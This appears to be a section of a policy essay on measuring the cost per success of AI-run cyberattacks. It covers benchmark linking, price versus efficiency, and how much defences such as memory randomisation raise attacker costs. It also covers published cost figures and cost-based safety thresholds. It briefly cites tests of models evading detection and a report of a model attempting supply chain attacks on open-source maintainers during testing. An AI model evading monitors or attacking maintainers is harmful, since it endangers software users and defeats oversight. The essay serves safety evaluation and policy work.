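### Replacing a task set

Every task set eventually becomes too easy or leaks. Before dropping it, the evaluator should run the same models on the old and new sets so that the two series can be linked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost per success on the old set falls from $40 to $20 in a year. A harder set then replaces it, and a success on that set costs $300 at the changeover and $150 a year later. A chart of dollar costs would jump from $20 to $300 at the changeover. A linked index starts at 100 and applies the new set's percentage change to the old set's last index value, so it falls to 50 and then to 25.

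Linking the two sets assumes that costs on both would have fallen at a similar rate. The evaluator can check this by running both sets for a year instead of a day.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 73% of Irregular's evasion tests, on what it labelled version 1 of the suite. GPT-6 Astra later scored 52%. Astra does much better than GPT-5.2 on Irregular's other tests, so the evasion tests have probably become harder. Measuring how much the ability to evade detection has improved would require results for both models on the same version.

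### Separating price from efficiency

The invented figures below follow the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard on a hidden task set:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest qualifying model | A | B | C |
| Tokens per success | 40 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Dollars per success | $40 | $16 | $4 |
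| Last year's model at this year's price | | A: $32 | B: $8 |

The cost per success falls by a factor of 10 over the two years. Tokens per success fall by a factor of 2 and the price per token by a factor of 5, so sellers' price cuts appear to account for most of the drop.

The last row leads to a different conclusion, that price cuts on existing models reduced the cost by a factor of 2.5 and switching to better models reduced it by a factor of 4. In the first year, the price of model A fell by a fifth, which cut the cost from $40 to $32, and switching to model B cut it to $16. In the second year, the price of model B halved, which cut the cost to $8, and switching to model C cut it to $4.

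Token counts alone miss part of the improvement from model B to model C, which uses as many tokens but at a lower price per token. The lower price reflects a gain in efficiency if C is a smaller model that can now do the same work, but not if its seller is just accepting less profit. Evaluators should therefore publish the current cost of last year's model for as long as it is on sale, along with the tokens and dollars the new model requires.

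### What a defence adds to the attacker's bill

The same measurements could show how much a security measure is worth. dyb proposes running identical tasks with a defence switched on and off, and reporting

ratio = token cost per success with the defence / token cost per success without it

If an attack run without the defence uses 10 million tokens and succeeds half the time, each success takes 20 million tokens on average. If a run against the defence uses 15 million tokens and succeeds one time in ten, each success takes 150 million, or 7.5 times as many. According to dyb, there is essentially no peer-reviewed figure of this kind for any standard protection.

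ExploitGym comes close to providing one. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities and lets evaluators switch common protections on and off, including one that places programs at unpredictable memory addresses. The researchers first ran the models without the protections, then repeated each model's successful tasks with them:

| Model | Successes without protections | Successes with protections |
|---|---|---|
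| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The study gives costs only for the runs without protections. If every run had cost the same, the ratio on these tasks would be about 3.5 for Mythos Preview, 5.7 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.4. These estimates are very rough. They could be too high because some of the tasks might have failed on a second run even without protections, or too low because runs against protections may have taken longer. Still, a protection probably raises the cost by a larger factor for a weaker model, so a ratio is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the model.

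Other studies have measured related quantities. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) recorded the cost of running three GPT-4o-based agents while they were trapped in a defender's decoy designed to waste their tokens. That cost depended on how complex the decoy was and on the limit at which the researchers stopped the agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers with and without AI defenders, but reports only the defenders' costs for those tests. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) compares a score for the attacker's effort with the defender's costs, and describes its worked result of about 0.5 as illustrative. None of these is the ratio dyb asked for, and nobody appears to have published it.

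### Who publishes costs

OpenAI began publishing Irregular's cost per success in the system card for GPT-5.2. The three averages, between $3.70 and $12.90, were based on the assumption that the model would be priced the same as GPT-5. OpenAI did not publish token counts with them. Irregular notes that Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the success rate and average cost per trial on CyberGym, which readers can use to calculate the expected cost per success.

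Irregular's later public summaries are less precise. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 had a lower cost per success than GPT-5.4 but gave neither figure. For some of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, the published measure is time. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model took 29 hours to produce a working browser exploit, then 12 more to adapt it to the official release. Converting these hours into dollars would require knowing how many agents ran and how many tokens they used.

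AISI has published some of the most useful cost figures, including those for The Last Ones and Zero Energy, but they appear in separate articles about different tasks and budgets. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI mainly adds evidence about how far open-weight models lag. AISI and CAISI are the best placed to publish a regular series of cost measurements because they have secret tasks, access to unreleased models and no product to sell. Kassianik and colleagues already use a good format, which lists the spending limit, refusals, total cost and cost per solved exercise for each model, but their exercises are public.

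### What a cost threshold would have to specify

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability levels that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, but the definition does not include cost. In early 2025, one of the cyber levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to reducing the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Measuring such a reduction requires a baseline, such as the basket of attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues priced without AI.

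A threshold in dollars would have to specify:

- the attack, the target and its defences
- the required chance of success and the number of attempts
- the attacker's skills, tools and access to models
- which costs count, and the date of the prices
- who measures the cost, and what the developer must do if a model crosses the threshold

Irregular recommends basing such limits on what the relevant attackers can afford, plus its safety margin. If the limit is $1,000 and attackers might spend only a fifth as much as the evaluator for the same result, the safeguards should apply once the measured cost falls below $5,000.

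The task also has to still be expensive. Quantro's agents already exploit many known vulnerabilities for a few dollars, so a $1,000 threshold for that task would no longer distinguish between models. The threshold could still distinguish between them for exploits against well-protected software, such as the Windows kernel exploits that cost nearly $2,000 each.

A model can cross a cost threshold after its release because prices fall, even if the model itself doesn't change. An attack that costs $1,500 at launch costs $750 if the seller halves its prices. The developer of a closed model could recalculate the cost of an attack before every price cut. Other companies set the prices for an open-weight model, so its developer would have to allow for future price cuts before releasing the weights.
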